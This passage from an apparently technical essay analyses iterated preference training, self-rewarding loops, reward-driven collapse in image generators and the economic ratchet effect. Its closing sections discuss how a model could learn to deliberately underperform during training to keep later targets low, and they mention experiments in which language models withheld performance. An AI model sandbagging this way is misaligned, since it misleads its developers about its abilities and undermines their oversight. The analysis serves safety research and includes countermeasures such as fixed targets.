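The same researchers found that the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably with iterated DPO. In every cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the traits grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs.

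The models usually became less coherent as their traits grew. In the imitation runs, some models ended up repeating emojis. Under DPO, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while the traits grew, but sentences became much shorter. Someone who tracked only coherence could therefore deploy a model with a greatly exaggerated trait. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for this kind of exaggeration, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

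When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait's growth mostly disappeared. The trait still grew with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but it stopped growing after the second cycle.

DPO's exact solution doesn't explain why restarting helped so much. Let P₀ be the initial model's probability for an answer and P the latest model's. With preferred answers drawn from P and rejected ones from P₀, fully converged DPO multiplies the reference model's probability by (P/P₀)^(1/β) and rescales. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which in this study is the model that the cycle starts from. Apart from the rescaling, the new model's log-ratio to P₀ is

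- after a restart: (1/β) · log(P/P₀)
- after continuing: (1 + 1/β) · log(P/P₀)

With β = 0.1, one of the values in the study, a cycle trained to the exact solution would multiply the existing difference from the initial model by 10 after a restart and by 11 after continuing, so the trait should grow rapidly either way. In the experiments, restarting and continuing gave very different results, so each cycle probably covered only a small part of the distance to the exact solution. Restarting discards that movement, while continuing adds it to the movement from earlier cycles. The exception fits this explanation, because a constant learning rate and more data let a model move further in one cycle.

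Restarting therefore seems to protect a model only when each round of training is short. All these runs used small datasets, and the researchers measured each trait with only 12 questions, so the results may not carry over to commercial-scale training.

### When the model supplies its own reward

In self-rewarding training, the model both writes the answers and scores them, with no outside judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a theory of the loop. They use a simple self-score, the logarithm of the model's own probability for the answer:

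r(y) = log π(y)

Each round trains the model with a DPO-style loss, using the current model as the reference. If training reaches its exact optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, and unlikely ones disappear.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and β = 1, so that each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After one round they are 46%, 36% and 18%. After four rounds they are 89%, 11% and 0.05%. If the second answer is correct, training has cut its probability by more than two-thirds.

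Fu and colleagues prove that the final model will be confident on most prompts. For a small number δ, the share of prompts on which its favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms, at most

1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples per round, T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the original model's probability for its favourite answer. A high κ₀ means that the original model was unsure. The proof makes these assumptions:

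- The set of models that training can reach includes the optimum.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has a probability of at least c.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability.
- β is at most of order 1/√n.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model. Their own definitions greatly weaken that conclusion. The favourite answer's probability is at least c from the start, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. Running more rounds therefore lowers the bound by at most half. The limit on β also leaves little for later rounds to do. With 10,000 samples, it makes β about 0.01, so a single exact round raises probabilities to roughly the hundredth power.

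The bound is too loose to be useful for long answers. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and the most likely 1,000-token answer has a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵. Since c can be no higher than the probability of the most likely answer, the number of samples needed for a meaningful guarantee becomes impossibly large.

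The guarantee also doesn't cover correctness or people's preferences. Under the theorem, a model becomes nearly certain to give whichever answer it already favours, which helps if that answer is usually right and entrenches errors if it isn't. Its answers also become less varied as a result.

The theory also cannot explain wordiness, because all answers in it have the same length. If lengths varied, its reward would tend to favour short answers, since each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, however, implicit DPO rewards led to longer answers. Self-rewarding loops can therefore differ in whether they shorten or lengthen answers.

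### Collapse in an image generator

Image generators show how small differences in reward can remove variety. A *flow model* starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a picture, in directions that a neural network predicts. A simple way to train it is to generate pictures, weight each by its reward, and train the network to reproduce them. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, derive what happens if every round does this exactly. After k rounds, the relative frequency of pictures x and y is

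(r(x)/r(y))ᵏ × their original relative frequency

Suppose two kinds of picture start out equally common, with rewards of 1.1 and 1.0. The higher-reward kind is 2.6 times as common after ten rounds and 117 times as common after fifty, by which point the other kind has almost disappeared even though its reward is only about 10% lower.

SIFR (stable signed flow reinforcement) replaces the reward with an advantage like GRPO's, which is negative for pictures with below-average scores. Training therefore increases the network's error on those pictures instead of just giving them less weight. This is risky because the error can grow without bound, so SIFR limits how far the predicted directions may move from those of a reference model, which is a moving average of recent versions. Training raises the penalty λ for further movement when the model exceeds this *drift budget* and lowers it when the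 model stays within the budget.

The researchers tested each part on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with 2.5 billion parameters. Training collapsed when they set the negative advantages to zero, with or without the drift penalty. It also collapsed when they kept the negative advantages but removed the penalty. Training was stable only when they used both.

Mathematically, the negative signal doesn't seem to stop selection from concentrating on the best pictures. The exact solution adds λ to every advantage. Advantages average zero, so when λ is large enough to make all the weights positive, one round multiplies a picture's probability by about 1 + A/λ, where A is its advantage. Better pictures therefore still gain on worse ones in every round, but more slowly when λ is large.

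Signed weights may help because they cancel out self-imitation. With only positive weights, the network also trains to reproduce its average picture, and the small errors in each copy can build up. Signed weights sum to zero, which leaves only the contrast between better and worse pictures. Rejected answers play a similar role when GRPO trains language models, and they slowed the loss of variety compared with RAFT++.

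On Cosmos 3 Super, a generator with 64 billion parameters, SIFR's reward was still rising after 2,000 rounds, while two competing methods had levelled off. After 500 rounds of training on three rewards together, SIFR also led on four scores that the training had not used. But Liao and colleagues compare the methods mainly by reward, which is weak evidence of how varied the pictures remained. The drift budget also limits only the distance from a recent model, so the total distance from the original can keep growing.

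### Selecting by more than one standard

A single score has one highest level, and repeated selection drives the model towards it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop that switches between two scores. Each selection uses reward 1 with probability q and reward 2 otherwise. With many candidates per selection, one round multiplies an output's probability by

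q · e^(r₁)/E[e^(r₁)] + (1 − q) · e^(r₂)/E[e^(r₂)]

The average in each denominator keeps outputs that suit the losing reward from disappearing. If outputs that suit reward 2 become rare, the average of e^(r₂) falls, so the remaining ones gain more each time selection uses reward 2.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing a mixture of the outputs favoured by each reward, provided that the two rewards favour separate groups and the share of all other outputs shrinks every round. How closely the mixture follows q depends on how low each reward scores the outputs that the other favours. Suppose each reward is used for half of the selections, and an output counts as near-optimal if it scores within 0.1 of the maximum. If the near-optimal outputs for each reward score at least 3 below the maximum on the other, each group ends up with between 47% and 53% of the total. If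 the gap is only 1, the guaranteed range widens to between 9% and 91%.

Adding the two scores wouldn't have the same effect, because the sum is a single score with one highest level. Alternating also protects only variety that raises at least one of the scores, so rhyming poems would still be at risk if rhyme raised neither score.

The standard used to select samples may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift along with the model's output. This can change where the loop settles, and it adds the risk that people's preferences drift to the risk of losing diversity.

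### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where each round starts, what they select and which older data they keep:

| Training | Each round starts from | What wins selection | Older data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, up to version 3 | Base model | Highest reward-model score | None | Worse at rhyming |
| Llama 2, later versions | Base model | Highest reward-model score | Best samples from all rounds | Reported recovery |
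| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Initial model | No selection | None | Traits usually persist or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | Initial model | Latest model's answers | Rejected answers from the initial model | Traits mostly don't grow |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | Latest model | Latest model's answers | Rejected answers from the initial model | Traits often grow |
| Liao and colleagues, positive weights | Latest model | Above-average pictures | None | Collapse |

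Restarting removes changes stored in the weights but not those stored in the data. It mostly stopped traits from growing under DPO, but Llama 2 got worse at rhyming even though its training restarted every time. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that addresses both kinds of change by training the same base model afresh in every round on all the verified data collected so far. A strong separate labeller answers the new instructions, so errors in the model's own answers don't return as training examples.

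Correlated traits change faster when selection is stronger. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with very many candidates per choice, t rounds of their loop have the same effect as reinforcement learning from the original model with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Adding rounds therefore weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, even if the developer changes no other settings.

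Mixing original or human data into each round's training data limits the drift that selection causes. In the earlier example, long answers made up half of the original outputs and won 60% of mixed pairs. Without original data, their share rises towards 100%. If a tenth of each round's training data comes from the original model, the share settles at 79%, and if half does, it settles at 55%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in such data also keeps the KL divergence from the original distribution bounded.

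Outside data can't fully make up for a bad filter. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) links the long-run result of retraining to the quality of the verifier that filters the samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* tests a hostile filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Adding real pictures moved the generator's output back towards the real mix of classes, but a limited number was not enough to counter the hostile selections.

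## Do learners hold back when good results raise their targets?

With a best-sample target, a good result now can make reward harder to earn later. People whose employers set targets this way sometimes produce less than they could, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a tyre worker from a 1931 study by Stanley Mathewson. The worker said that when one department raised its earnings to $12 a day, the factory immediately cut the rate it paid per piece. Workers there learned that the factory would pay at most $7 a day for the job, and from then on they took care not to produce more than that, although they could have.

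### Weitzman's trade-off

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models an enterprise that must weigh a larger reward for its current output against higher targets later. A two-year example shows the trade-off.

Suppose a worker can comfortably make 100 units a year and earns $1 for every unit above the target. For the worker, the effort of making x units beyond 100 is equivalent to losing x²/40 dollars. The first year's target is 100, and the second year's is halfway between the first target and the first year's output. No later target depends on the second year's output, so that year the worker makes 120 units, the point at which the effort of making one more would cancel out the $1 it earns. The table shows three choices of output for the first year.

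| First-year output | First-year bonus minus effort | Second-year target | Second-year bonus minus effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | 100 | $10 | $10 |
| 110 | $7.50 | 105 | $5 | $12.50 |
| 120 | $10 | 110 | $0 | $10 |

The worker does best by making 110 units in the first year. An extra unit that year earns $1 but raises the second year's target by half a unit, so it is worth only 50 cents. If the employer kept the target at 100, the worker would make 120 units in both years and gain $20.

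Restraint pays even more when there are many years to come. If the target always moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest output, an extra unit now raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. These increases add up to one whole unit, so the worker eventually gives back the entire bonus. The extra unit is worth something only because the bonus comes first and the losses come later. If the worker discounts future pay at a rate r per year, the unit is worth this share of the bonus:

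1 − λ/(r + λ) = r/(r + λ)

With λ = ½ and r = 10%, the share is one sixth, and the worker makes about 103 units a year instead of 120.

### Evidence from planning and the laboratory

The best-known example is Soviet planning. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) describes how planners raised a factory's target for later years when it met or exceeded its current one. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce. A manager could therefore hide spare capacity by producing less. Hidden capacity also makes the Soviet effect hard to measure, because a researcher would need to know how much each factory could have produced.

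In a laboratory, the researcher sets each worker's ability. Charness and colleagues had students play either firms that rent out a food stand or talented workers who run it, while a computer played less talented workers. The firm saw how much the worker produced in the first stage, then chose a low or high rent for the second stage, which counted double. A talented worker earned 69 points in total by producing a lot in the first stage and then facing the high rent, compared with 92.5 by holding back and then getting the low rent.

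The researchers compared a version without competition to two others, one with two firms for every worker and one with two workers for every firm. The table shows how often talented workers chose high output and how often firms then charged the high rent.

| Market | High output, one-stage game | High output, first of two stages | High rent after high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 92.9% | 37.9% | 92.5% |
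| Two firms per worker | 95.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Two workers per firm | 100% | 88.4% | 93.8% |

Without competition, most talented workers held back when a second stage was coming. At the rents that firms actually charged, holding back earned an average of about 88 points, compared with about 72 for high output. This version had only 14 talented workers. Nine of them rarely chose high output in the first stage, and four always did.

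Competition among firms and competition among workers each nearly eliminated the effect, but for different reasons. With two firms per worker, a worker who had revealed high talent still received at least one low-rent offer 97% of the time. With two workers per firm, firms did exploit what they learned about a worker's talent, but a worker who held back might not get the job again and so might never benefit from the lower rent.

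Two earlier laboratory studies had produced conflicting results. In one from 1998, most participants revealed their ability even when it cost them, perhaps because the game was complicated. In the other, from 1999, students and Chinese managers played the roles of planners and firms for high stakes. Productive firms held back, but the players took some time to learn to do this.

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had participants do real work, stuffing envelopes for two ten-minute periods at 20 cents per envelope. Those with a guaranteed rate averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period. Others knew that their rate would fall to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. Even someone fast enough to stuff 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second would earn more by stopping at 29 in the first, $18.40 instead of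 $17.10.

The participants held back substantially when the cut depended on their own output. They hardly did so when it depended on whether at least four people in a team of seven exceeded 29, because each person could work at full speed and hope that the others would slow down. Teams that could talk for three minutes beforehand did hold back. Holding back also made people less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less.

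### Two field experiments

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) provides strong evidence from an ordinary workplace, a tree-planting company, that workers hold back when high output could keep their pay rate from rising. In the experiment, planters started on some land at a trial rate per tree. The company would raise that rate if, after a few days, average productivity was lower than on similar land where it had committed to its rate. Productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment. The reduction was smaller when planters had less time to benefit from a higher rate.

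Warehouse workers hardly slowed down under a similar incentive. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, randomly divided 1,294 new employees into two groups. For one group, speed in weeks 4 to 6 determined half of the target for weeks 7 to 9, while the other group's targets did not depend on its own speed in those weeks. A model of fully rational workers predicted that the first group would slow down by at least 5.5%. The measured reduction in speed was 0.1%, with a confidence interval from a 1.2% reduction to a 1.0% increase. In a second trial, which lasted ten months and based targets on the speed of several workers, the reduction was about 1%.

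These workers did care about bonuses, since introducing fixed targets had raised their effort by about 12.5%. Most seem to have overlooked how their speed affected later targets. When the researchers asked workers from the same warehouse how best to respond to a similar scheme online, only 19% mentioned this effect. In a simpler version of the scheme, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back considerably more.

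The planters' rule was probably easier to understand, which may explain why they responded so strongly. People therefore hold back only if they notice that their current output affects future targets and expect to still be there when the target changes.

Evidence from ordinary company records is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers and executives, warns that the tests used in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

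### What an ordinary update leaves out

A model trained on a best-sample target also faces a link between present outputs and later targets, but the usual update ignores it. Let τ₁ be the target in one round and τ₂ the target in the next, which depends on the first output, y₁. An ordinary policy gradient weights y₁ by R(y₁, τ₁), its reward under the current target. To maximise the total reward over both rounds, the weight would have to be

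R(y₁, τ₁) + R(y₂, τ₂)

because y₁ affects the second reward through τ₂. Any incentive to keep the next target low comes from the second term, which ordinary training leaves out.

In the earlier example of programs checked by ten tests, suppose the threshold is 6. A program that passes 7 tests leaves the threshold at 6, while one that passes 9 raises it to 8. In the next round, the policy has a 60% chance of clearing a threshold of 6 and a 20% chance of clearing a threshold of 8. With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected later reward is +0.2 if the threshold stays at 6 and −0.6 if it rises to 8. An ordinary update gives both programs a weight of +1. An update that also counted the later reward would give the program with 7 passes a weight of +1.2 and the one with 9 passes only +0.4, so training would favour the worse program.

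Counting later rewards can also remove the incentive to improve. Suppose the reward is the current score minus the previous round's score. In a single round, the previous score is just a baseline. Over two rounds, the total reward is

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) = s₂ − s₀

The first round's score, s₁, no longer appears in this total, so a learner that maximised the total would gain nothing directly from scoring well in that round.

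Much the same would happen in Ranked Reward if the agent's credit for a packing included its effect on later rewards. A packing that rises above the threshold earns a better reward, but it also raises the threshold slightly while its score is among the 250 that set it. About one of the next 250 packings then loses its +1, so the agent would gain almost nothing from the improvement. Ranked Reward trains the agent on each packing using only that packing's own reward, so it creates no incentive to hold back.

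A policy's scores can therefore stop rising for reasons other than holding back. The policy may have run out of varied outputs, or its reward may not favour improvement. Ranked Reward prevents the second problem by breaking ties with a coin flip.

### When restraint could pay

A model could learn to hold back without planning to if one training episode contained several target resets. For example, a model might make ten attempts at a program with ten tests and earn one point each time it beats its own record. If it passes all ten tests on the first attempt, it earns one point and can't earn any more. If it passes one more test on each attempt, it earns ten points. An update that credits every attempt with the whole episode's reward would teach the model to improve slowly. Rewarding the size of each improvement would remove the advantage of improving slowly, because both sequences would then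 earn ten points.

Developers could create a similar incentive by choosing training settings according to the total reward earned over a run. With a threshold at the 75th percentile of recent scores, a run that quickly reaches its best level and stays there earns +1 on only about a quarter of its later outputs. A run that improves gradually exceeds its threshold more often. Selection by total reward would therefore favour slow improvement, even though each update within a run used only the current reward. Comparing the final models on a fixed test avoids this.

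A model might also hold back because it reasons about its own training. It would have to know or guess how its outputs affect later targets, prefer those targets to stay low, and be able to produce worse outputs on purpose. In the warehouse results, even people who had been told the rule often failed to act on it, though a capable model might make the connection more reliably. A model that made the connection still might not prefer low targets, since an update based on present reward doesn't directly train it to care about future ones. The motive would probably be strongest under a best-so-far target, because a new record raises the target permanently.

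Experiments have shown that language models can withhold performance during training under some conditions, but none of the best-known ones involved a best-sample target.

Selection also works against a model that holds back only some of the time. If its full-effort outputs always score higher, they spread in the same way as exploits. With best-of-8 selection and perfect imitation, their share would grow from 10% to 57% after one round and 99.9% after two. If only one output in a thousand starts at full effort, the share would still pass 98% after four rounds. Only a model that holds back in practically every sample could keep the target low for long.

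A developer worried that a model will hold back can set the targets in advance, as the tree-planting company did. Gulcehre and colleagues did this with most of their translation thresholds. The model's outputs then can't raise later thresholds, but the developer has to guess how quickly the model will improve.
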